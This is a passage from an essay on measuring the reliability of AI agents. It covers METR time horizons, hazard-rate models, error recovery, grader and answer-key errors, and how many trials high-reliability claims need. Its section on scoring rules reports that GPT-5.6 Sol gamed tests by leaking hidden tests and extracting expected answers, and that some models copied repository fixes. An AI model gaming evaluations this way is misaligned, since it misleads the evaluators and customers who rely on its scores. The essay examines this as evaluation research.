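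The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50 percent horizon when METR (2026) published a research note in March on how modelling choices affect its results. The model's 50 percent horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes. A corrected figure in the note implies a measured 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, less than a third of the prediction.

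These measurements are rough, and METR (2026), in a separate note on the limits of time horizons, puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. It also reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, so a company can't apply a software horizon to an agent that clicks through web forms. For the newest systems, even the 50 percent horizon is hard to measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

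### Why are the high-reliability horizons so short?

One explanation is that agents are most likely to fail early. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose risk of failure changes with age:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

where $s$ stretches or shrinks the time scale. If $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the work goes on. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, with values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones and 0.37 for people. At $k = 0.6$, the 80 percent horizon is 0.15 times the 50 percent one, which is closer to what METR measured.

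This persuaded Ord, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he dropped the assumption that the hazard rate is constant. If he is right, an agent that has worked well for an hour is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

But the same pattern can appear when every task has a constant hazard, as long as some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Over the whole set, its 50 percent horizon is about 49 minutes and its 80 percent horizon is about 7 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. The overall failure rate falls with length because the agent fails the harder tasks early, which leaves mostly easier ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

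METR's data suggest that tasks of similar length differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows mathematically that METR's curves can't determine whether an agent's hazard falls, stays constant or rises within a task. Whenever the 80 percent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 percent one, as with Opus 4.6, the curve is compatible with all three. Repeated runs can help, because an agent with a constant hazard is as likely to pass a task in two separate runs as to pass a task of double the length in one run. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model.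 For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks that people had actually timed.

Zhao's test relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, so others should check it. But the basic objection to Hamilton's reading doesn't depend on the test. A good first hour is not yet a good reason for a company to relax its supervision of an agent.

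Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with its length. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose steadily with length for shorter and longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The chance of failure per human-minute can't be constant if tasks can get ten times longer without getting much harder.

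Part of the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons comes from how METR calculates them. Its curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent one. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

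Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the true length. It thinks correcting for this would raise 80 percent horizons by perhaps 20 percent, but it can't rule out anything from no change to 50 percent. Neither correction would raise Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon to the 3 hours 51 minutes that the half-life model predicts.

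Statisticians also disagree about how much the varying difficulty of tasks matters. Moss modelled this variation explicitly and got an 80 percent horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes, for an AI system that a METR commenter took to be Claude Opus 4.5. Another statistician, who works with METR, replied that a similar statistical model of his had produced 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected that Moss's result was so low because it included tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated.

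### Why METR does not publish 99 percent horizons

Experts already disagree this much about the 80 percent horizon, and a 99 percent horizon is much harder to measure. METR says it would need many more tasks and that they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks could also change the result. At 99 percent, an agent is allowed one failure in 100, so a single task with a faulty grader can use that up. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues did not think they could measure even a 95 percent horizon with confidence.

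Extrapolating from the 50 and 80 percent horizons doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on the choice of curve. The table below shows extrapolations for Opus 4.6 using three curves. The half-life curve matches the model's 50 percent horizon, and the other two match both horizons.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life (constant hazard) | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min | 10 minutes |
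| METR's curve | 1 h 10 min | 18 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Weibull | 1 h 10 min | 15 minutes | 7 seconds |

METR's curve and the Weibull curve give nearly the same time horizon at 90 percent success, but their horizons at 99 percent differ by almost a factor of three. Ord reports a larger gap in Hamilton's fits to the full data, where the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. Hamilton found that the two curves fit the data about equally well, and estimated that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

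AI agents may also be unable to reach very high reliability on any task, however short. METR tried a version of its curve with a ceiling of 99.5 percent, partly because research suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. That curve has no 99.9 percent horizon, so a company could not get an agent with that ceiling to 99.9 percent reliability by dividing its work into smaller tasks.

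The 50 and 80 percent horizons have had similar doubling times, so METR expects 99 percent horizons to grow at about the same pace. Even if METR is right, a company would not know how long a task an agent can complete today with 99 percent reliability. It would do better to measure how often the agent fails on the company's own tasks, at the length it plans to use.

### Recovering from mistakes

So far, any failed step has ruined the task, but agents can notice a mistake and repair it. Let $q$ be the failure rate per step and $r$ the share of failed steps that the agent repairs in time. The effective failure rate per step is then $q(1-r)$, and the chance of completing $n$ steps becomes

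$$\bigl(1-q(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

An agent that fails on 1 percent of steps and repairs none of its mistakes completes 37 percent of 100-step tasks. Repairing half of its mistakes raises this to 61 percent. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90 percent, the same rate as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none.

Repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong, but this usually lowers the success rate only slightly. The agent above makes about one mistake per task. If each repair takes ten steps, a 100-step task grows to about 110 steps, and the agent's success rate falls by about one percentage point.

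Mistakes that nobody can undo are a bigger problem. An agent can rewrite a faulty function, but it can't cancel a payment that a bank has already made. If one in ten failures can't be undone, $r$ can't exceed 0.9, however carefully the agent checks its work. An agent that misreads a request may also check its work against that misreading and find nothing wrong.

The evidence on $r$ is mostly indirect. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and 32 runs by a later system. They found that the later system adapted to mistakes much better, while the earlier one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. This suggests that $r$ has risen but doesn't show what its value is.

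In METR's data, people's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would leave them with about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 percent. Hamilton thinks people may be better than AI agents at correcting errors, an explanation Ord had also considered. But the human results combine people of different abilities, which could produce a slow decline even if nobody corrected anything.

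Sinha and colleagues' experiment shows that when models answer without reasoning, each error left in the record makes later errors more likely. A repair may therefore need to remove the error from the record as well as correct the total. Outside checks, such as a vote among several copies of the model at each step, can also catch mistakes that the agent would miss.

Measuring $r$ directly would take a different kind of experiment. Zhao suggests running the same task repeatedly at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors, which would help separate recovery from self-conditioning and from differences in difficulty. A company could run a simple version by inserting 200 known mistakes at random points in an agent's work. If the agent repaired 180 of them, $r$ would be about 0.9 for those mistakes. It might well be lower for the agent's own mistakes, which the agent is likely to find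 more plausible.

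## Whether the benchmark can show the last one percent

A company that can tolerate only one failure in 2,000 tasks needs to know whether a system is that reliable. The recorded failures aren't enough to establish this, because grading has errors too. A correct answer can be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong, and a wrong answer can pass because the test is weak. These errors hardly matter when a system fails half of its tasks, but they can far outnumber the real failures when it fails one task in 10,000.

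### How grader errors hide real ones

Let $e$ be the system's true failure rate, $a$ the share of correct answers that the grader wrongly fails, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it wrongly passes. The grader records a failure when it catches a wrong answer or rejects a right one, so the recorded failure rate is

$$f = e(1-b) + (1-e)a$$

Suppose that a grader fails 0.5 percent of correct answers and passes 10 percent of wrong ones.

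| True failure rate | Recorded failure rate | Share of recorded failures that are grader errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.45% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.40% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 85% |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 98% |

A system that is 99.99 percent reliable fails one hundredth as often as one that is 99 percent reliable, but this grader records more than a third as many failures for the first system as for the second.

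An evaluator who knows $a$ and $b$ can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$e = \frac{f-a}{1-a-b}$$

At high reliability, this requires knowing $a$ very precisely. If $a$ is 0.5 percent, a recorded failure rate of 0.509 percent means the true failure rate is 0.01 percent. If $a$ is instead 0.4 percent, the true failure rate is about 0.12 percent, about twelve times as high.

Running the benchmark more times doesn't help much, because most grader errors are tied to particular tasks and recur in every run. On HumanEval, a single broken problem would give a perfect system a failure rate of 0.6 percent, which is enough to keep it from scoring 99.9 percent.

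False passes are harder to notice. If a system fails 1 percent of its tasks, and the grader passes half of those failures and wrongly fails 0.5 percent of correct answers, the recorded failure rate is still about 1 percent. The two kinds of error cancel out in the total, even though the grader missed half of the actual failures and about half of the ones it recorded were correct answers.

### Answer keys

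A benchmark marks correct answers wrong when its answer key has mistakes or its questions are unclear. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for these faults in fifteen older benchmarks, including several that people considered saturated. They gave each question to several models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. For example, one question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, contradicts itself by giving the number of cattle stalls first as ten and then as twenty.

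When 300 GSM8K questions were checked for errors, 26 were removed and the answer to one was corrected. The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the recorded failures had come from flaws in the benchmark. Such flaws accounted for 77 percent of failures on SVAMP, another set of math word problems, but only 5 percent on high-school math questions from MMLU.

The researchers called their cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, and on most of them every model from 2024 or early 2025 still made at least one real mistake. Some of these mistakes revealed a pattern that anyone who blamed the last few percent on bad questions would have missed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. When the researchers wrote similar division problems whose answers were prime numbers, it made this mistake 20 percent of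 the time.

Vendrow and colleagues point out that they may have missed some faults. If the answer key is wrong and every model gives the same wrong answer, their method does not flag the question for review.

Answer keys for agent tasks can be much worse. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose significantly, and agents' confidence ratings matched their results better, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong due to a faulty key looks overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that fails a broken task every time is already perfectly consistent.

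Expert authors make these mistakes too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark whose typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338 in the set.

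Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the corrections and rankings stayed broadly similar. A benchmark with a faulty answer key can therefore still be good enough to compare models, as long as the errors lower all their scores about equally, but it can't show how often the best model fails.

### Unit tests

Unit tests can accept any program that behaves correctly, instead of requiring one stored answer. But they can be too weak or too strict. HumanEval's tests were too weak, so pass rates fell on HumanEval+, which has more tests.

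Tests from real software projects are often too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular fix. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, each graded by tests that came with the original repair. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required specific code details that weren't part of the task. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the description left out. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

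OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4 percent. But even if all the unaudited tasks are sound, about 16 percent of the benchmark is faulty.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these, and human engineers confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, while others have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass.

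Graders can also score the results of good tests incorrectly. *VerifierBench* (2026) excluded 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because its grading program counted skipped tests as passed. The SWE-bench grader had a fault that gave full credit when there were no tests, so an attempt that did nothing could pass.

### Model judges

A model judge can recognize a correct answer in an unexpected form, which makes it useful for reports and other open-ended work, but it can also reject correct work. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, uses both test programs and an AI reviewer. The task writers read GPT-6 Astra's runs to explain its failures, and a second team checked their explanations against the records. They found that 9 of the 168 runs had failed despite producing correct results.

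These nine are 5.4 percent of all runs. The false-fail rate $a$ is at least that high, because its denominator includes only runs with correct results. A benchmark with this error rate could not show that a perfect system was even 95 percent reliable until someone corrected the verdicts.

Taking the majority of several verdicts on the same answer reduces a judge's random errors, but not the errors that come from misunderstanding the subject. If the judge is a copy of the model it grades, it may accept exactly the mistakes the model makes.

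A company can estimate both error rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with careful human ones. A random sample gives a poor estimate of $b$, though, because a system that is right 99 percent of the time will produce only about five wrong answers in 500. Adding a few hundred answers known to be wrong gives a better estimate, especially if they resemble the system's own mistakes.

### Human raters

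Evaluators usually check other graders against people, but people make mistakes even on easy material. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their high-school math questions with a separate review by human experts, and the two agreed on 99. On the other question, an expert had accidentally changed a correct answer to a wrong one. That suggests an error rate of very roughly 1 percent, which is far too high to confirm 99.99 percent reliability.

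Raters agree less often when they have to explain what is wrong. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers' judgments matched the AI agents' categories in 74 percent of cases. The engineers often saw several faults where the agents reported one. But "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a task the agents had flagged.

A high agreement rate can also mislead when nearly every answer is correct. Two raters who pass everything without reading it agree 100 percent of the time and catch no failures. A better check is how often both raters fail an answer that at least one of them failed.

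Grading errors can fall a lot if two people grade each answer separately and a third settles their disagreements. If each rater errs on 1 answer in 100 and their errors are independent, both err on the same answer only once in 10,000. They disagree on about 2 percent of answers, so the third person has little to read. But if a tenth of each rater's errors come from something they share, such as an unclear grading guide, both err together on about 1 answer in 900. The third person never sees those answers, because the raters agree on them, and will also get some of the disputed answers wrong.

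Shared errors can be very common. Three experts independently reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it, and the later audit still found about 80 faulty ones. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar process for BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, with two independent annotators and an expert reviewer. Yet *SALUS* (2026) found errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen BIRD tasks. The BIRD team had changed only 21 of those 68 when it updated the benchmark in November 2025.

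Adding more reviewers who work in the same way may therefore achieve little. Having one reviewer solve the task without seeing the answer key is probably more useful, because that reviewer can't simply accept a wrong answer.

### When a score is too high

If a fifth of the answers in a key are wrong, a system that gives only correct answers will score 80 percent. A system that scores 90 percent must have matched some of the wrong answers. It might have made the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key, but this is unlikely when the answers are long or arbitrary. More likely, it saw the key's answers in training.

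OpenAI noticed this warning sign in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the Django web framework had added this parameter around version 4.1. The code, fixes and release notes are public, and developers commonly train models on such material.

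To see how extensive the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of both the description and the repair when given only a task's identifier.

Exposure to the benchmark's answers is easiest to see on broken tasks. It can also raise scores on sound tasks, where a memorized fix looks the same as one the system worked out. This is a reason to keep broken tasks after removing them from the score, since a new system that passes many of them has probably seen the answers.

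The evidence from SWE-bench Pro is less clear. The best scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks had been impossible, honest work could have earned at most 70 percent, but some broken tasks have weak tests that make passing easier. The engineers marked 34.1 percent of the tasks as broken, including 9.4 percent of the benchmark where they chose weak tests as the main fault. Without those, about 25 percent would be impossible, so the ceiling would be about 75 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, puts the unsolvable share at 15 to 24 percent, which would allow a score of 76 to 85 percent. A model can also sometimes guess the name that a strict test expects. A score of 80.3 percent is therefore a good reason to inspect the passing solutions, but it doesn't prove exposure.

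At least some of those passes came from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' stored histories instead of working them out.

### When the definition of success decides the result

An evaluator who catches a model copying an answer still has to decide how to score the run. This choice mattered more than anything else in a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in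 its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

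Switching from the first rule to the last multiplies the result by at least 24. Under METR's usual rule, the confidence interval spans a factor of eight, so the choice of scoring rule affected the result more than statistical uncertainty did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

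METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research work.

For a company deciding whether to use such a model, counting cheating as failure is the sensible rule, because a customer who asks for a working program has no use for code that merely gets past the tests. This rule may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the loophole had been closed. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes mixes skill at programming with skill at finding loopholes.

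METR also thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator should therefore write down what is forbidden, tell the model, and set the scoring rule before seeing any results. Undetected cheating still counts as success, because the rule applies only to cheating that someone detects.

### Cleaning the benchmark

A benchmark task can be checked before any AI system attempts it. Its reference solution should pass, and an attempt that does nothing should fail. *Veritas* (2026) tried this on 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the reference solution failed on 22 of them. The researchers attributed these failures to how the tasks ran on their computers and excluded those tasks. Without the check, they could have blamed the models for failing them.

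The next step is to read every recorded failure by hand, which becomes easier as systems improve. In 10,000 runs, a system with a true failure rate of 0.01 percent will produce about one real failure, and a grader that wrongly fails 0.5 percent of correct answers will add about 50 false ones. Someone can read all 51 and remove most of the false ones.

Readers can be too quick to blame the system for a failed test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a coding benchmark whose developers found 28 faults in their own graders, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, they had first blamed the model. One useful sign of a fault was that several separately generated programs gave the same answer, but it differed from the key. This isn't proof, since models can share a mistake, but it shows where to look. The developers also solved each case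 themselves by following the instructions exactly, which exposed passing thresholds that no correct program could reach.

An evaluator who reviews only recorded failures can raise a system's score but not lower it, because false passes go unexamined. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 recorded failures and reports that it could not estimate false passes from them. A sample of passes therefore needs the same scrutiny. If 1 percent of passes are false, a random sample of 300 will contain about three. A model can help by flagging suspicious passes outside the sample.

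In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) combined these methods on CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which agents rerun the code behind research papers. They read every failed task and used a model to flag suspicious runs, which they checked by hand. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Some agents, for example, could read the answer in an existing output file without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems, so a benchmark that looked sound when it was new may need rechecking once scores are high.

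Evaluators can then fix or drop each faulty task. Correcting a wrong answer key doesn't reduce coverage, but dropping ambiguous tasks makes the benchmark less like real work. Customers will still send ambiguous requests, and a system that scores 100 percent on the cleaned set may handle them badly. It would be better to move ambiguous tasks to a separate set, where the right response may be to ask a clarifying question.

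Evaluators should rescore every system on the repaired tasks. If they fix only the tasks that one system failed, that system gains an unfair advantage over others that failed on different faulty tasks. Rescoring can also reveal more faults. Nadgir and colleagues built a second set from 30 tasks in other fields. After the first review, they removed 12, edited 8 and added 6. They then read the failures from 12 more agents and removed another 5, leaving 19 tasks.

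## How many trials a claim of 99 or 99.99 percent needs

Removing faulty tasks makes a benchmark's results more accurate but leaves fewer tasks. A system that fails about one in seven tasks of the kind in Nadgir and colleagues' second set would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all 19 of them. Showing that a system is 99 percent reliable takes hundreds of tasks, and showing 99.99 percent reliability takes tens of thousands.

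### Counting tasks without a failure

As with the steps of a task, the chances multiply, so a system that fails each task independently with probability $q$ has a $(1-q)^n$ chance of passing $n$ tasks in a row. If the system does pass them all, the evaluator can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, every failure rate that would have made this result less than 5 percent likely. Setting $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of tasks needed:

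$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

It takes 299 tasks without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and 29,956 to show that it is below 0.01 percent. When the failure rate $q$ is small, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, the highest failure rate that the evaluator can't rule out after $n$ tasks without a failure is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

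If the system fails once, the evaluator has to add the chance of exactly one failure, $nq(1-q)^{n-1}$, to the chance of none. More tasks are then needed to bring the total below 5 percent.

| Failures seen | Tasks to show under 1% | Tasks to show under 0.1% | Tasks to show under 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 | about 63,000 |
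| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 | about 105,000 |

A perfect score on HumanEval's 164 problems only rules out failure rates above 1.8 percent, so it can't establish even 99 percent reliability. With one failure, about the average for o4-mini, the limit rises to 2.9 percent.

The evaluator has to choose the number of tasks before starting. Someone who plans 299 tasks, sees one failure and continues to 473 gives the system two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1 percent would then pass the test 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

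A zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails once in 200 tasks is better than 99 percent reliable, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure. A system would have to fail no more than about once in 2,800 tasks to have a 90 percent chance of passing. A longer test that allows some failures rejects fewer good systems. With 1,049 tasks and up to five failures allowed, the system that fails once in 200 tasks would pass about 57 percent of the time.

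### Error bars near 100 percent

Most published error bars come from a different method. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set. The score is then an estimate of how the system would do on the whole set. If a system passes a share $s$ of $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

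and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it.

This method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor near 100 percent. If a system passes all 164 HumanEval problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. If it passes 163, the interval runs from 98.2 to 100.6 percent, which includes impossible scores. For the same result, the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact probabilities, gives an interval from 96.6 percent to just under 100.

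In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that error bars based on the central limit theorem are usually far too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They consider the method appropriate for benchmarks with thousands. At very high reliability, even thousands may not be enough, because the approximation also needs a reasonable number of failures. With one failure in 10,000 tasks, the usual formula puts the upper limit of the failure rate at 0.03 percent, while the exact method puts it at 0.056 percent.

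*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate how hard each question is and how much each source of variation contributes to the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, common evaluation practice often relies on unstated assumptions, confuses different measures of performance or fails to quantify uncertainty adequately. A statistical model makes the assumptions explicit, but it can't replace missing data. If a system fails only one or two tasks, the results contain very little information about which tasks are hard for it.

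### More runs or more tasks?

Running each of HumanEval's 164 problems 183 times would give an evaluator 30,012 runs. If every run passed and the runs were independent, the evaluator could be 95 percent confident that the system fails less than 0.01 percent of its runs on those problems. But its failure rate on other problems could be much higher.

Suppose 1 percent of all programming problems are of a kind the system always gets wrong. A random set of 164 problems has a 19 percent chance of containing none of them, and in that case rerunning the same set will never reveal the weakness. A random set of 30,000 problems would contain about 300 of them.

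Miller shows how much repeated runs can help. If an evaluator runs each of $n$ tasks $K$ times, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \sigma^2/K}{n}$$

Here $\text{Var}(x)$ measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the $\sigma^2$ part, while more tasks reduce both. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and four times by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

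Miller advises against trying to avoid the problem by turning down the randomness in the model's answers, because this changes the behavior under test and can make the score less precise. In one of his examples with true-or-false questions, removing the randomness makes the variance three times the lowest that repeated runs could reach with it.

Different tasks can also be so similar that they give little more information than repeats. MGSM has 2,500 grade-school math questions, but they are 250 problems in several languages. A system that gets a problem wrong in French is likely to get it wrong in German too. To account for this, Miller groups related questions into clusters and includes the correlations within each cluster in the standard error. He compared this standard error with one that ignores clustering, using results from Anthropic models.

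| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Increase in standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (math) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,890 |

The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the increase. When all clusters have $m$ questions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the equivalent number of independent questions is

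$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Miller's figures for MGSM imply a correlation of about 0.28. A perfect score gives no way to estimate the correlation, because there are no failures to compare. Such a score would rule out failure rates above 0.12 percent if the questions were independent, but only rates above 1.2 percent if the system always passed or failed all versions of a problem together.

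A company that tests its system on 30,000 customer requests, generated from 300 templates by changing the names and dates, may have little more evidence than 300 requests would give.

### When testing can't be enough

Some targets are too strict to confirm by testing, even with unlimited tasks. Confirming aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 340 years to log that many hours.

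Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the reliability of such software is impossible to measure statistically because of the amount of testing required. They also rejected two proposed alternatives. Extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as engineers fix its bugs still takes far too much testing. If engineers instead write several versions of a program and let them vote, the calculated reliability depends on the versions failing independently, which nobody can confirm by experiment at the low failure rates this software requires.

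Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. Their reasoning also applies to tasks. Suppose an evaluator initially considers every failure rate equally likely, then sees $n$ tasks without a failure. The chance that the next $s$ tasks will also succeed is about $n/(n+s)$. After 30,000 successes, the chance that the next 30,000 tasks will all succeed is only about 50 percent. Raising that chance to 99 percent would take about 3 million successes.

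The service described earlier, which could tolerate one wrongly deleted account in 365 million tasks, would need to complete about 1.1 billion tasks without a wrongful deletion to confirm that it meets that limit. At a million tasks a day, this would take three years, and real customers would be at risk throughout.

Testing the AI system separately from the program that blocks wrongful deletions would be much faster. The company would need about 109,000 tasks without the AI system attempting a wrongful deletion, and about 30,000 attempted wrongful deletions, all blocked by the program. This would give 95 percent confidence in each part, and at least 90 percent confidence in both. But the company would have to create most of the attempted deletions itself, and the AI system's real attempts may be harder for the program to recognize. This problem is a version of Butler and Finelli's objection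 to assuming that failures are independent.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Evaluators usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them use this knowledge. They begin with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. After the test, they give more weight to the rates that make the observed results more likely. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely reduces the required number of tasks from 29,956 to 29,955, so evaluators need a prior based on evidence to shorten the test substantially.

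Suppose a company is 90 percent sure that a system fails once in 100,000 tasks, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 1,000. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the company can be 99.4 percent sure of the lower rate. Those 3,000 tasks are about a tenth of the number that the zero-failure formula gives for a claim of 99.99 percent reliability.

If the company instead thinks the higher failure rate would be one in 5,000, the same 3,000 successes raise its confidence only from 90 to 94 percent, because even a system with that rate would pass all the trials more than half the time. The company therefore needs evidence about how bad the system might be, as well as how likely it is to be good. Short tests are good at ruling out frequent failures, but they can't distinguish a system that just misses a strict target from one that meets it.

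Useful evidence for a prior includes an earlier version's results on similar work and technical limits that apply whatever the model does, such as having no permission to delete records. A high score on an unrelated benchmark is much weaker evidence. The developer's general confidence is weaker still, unless a record shows how often that confidence was justified.

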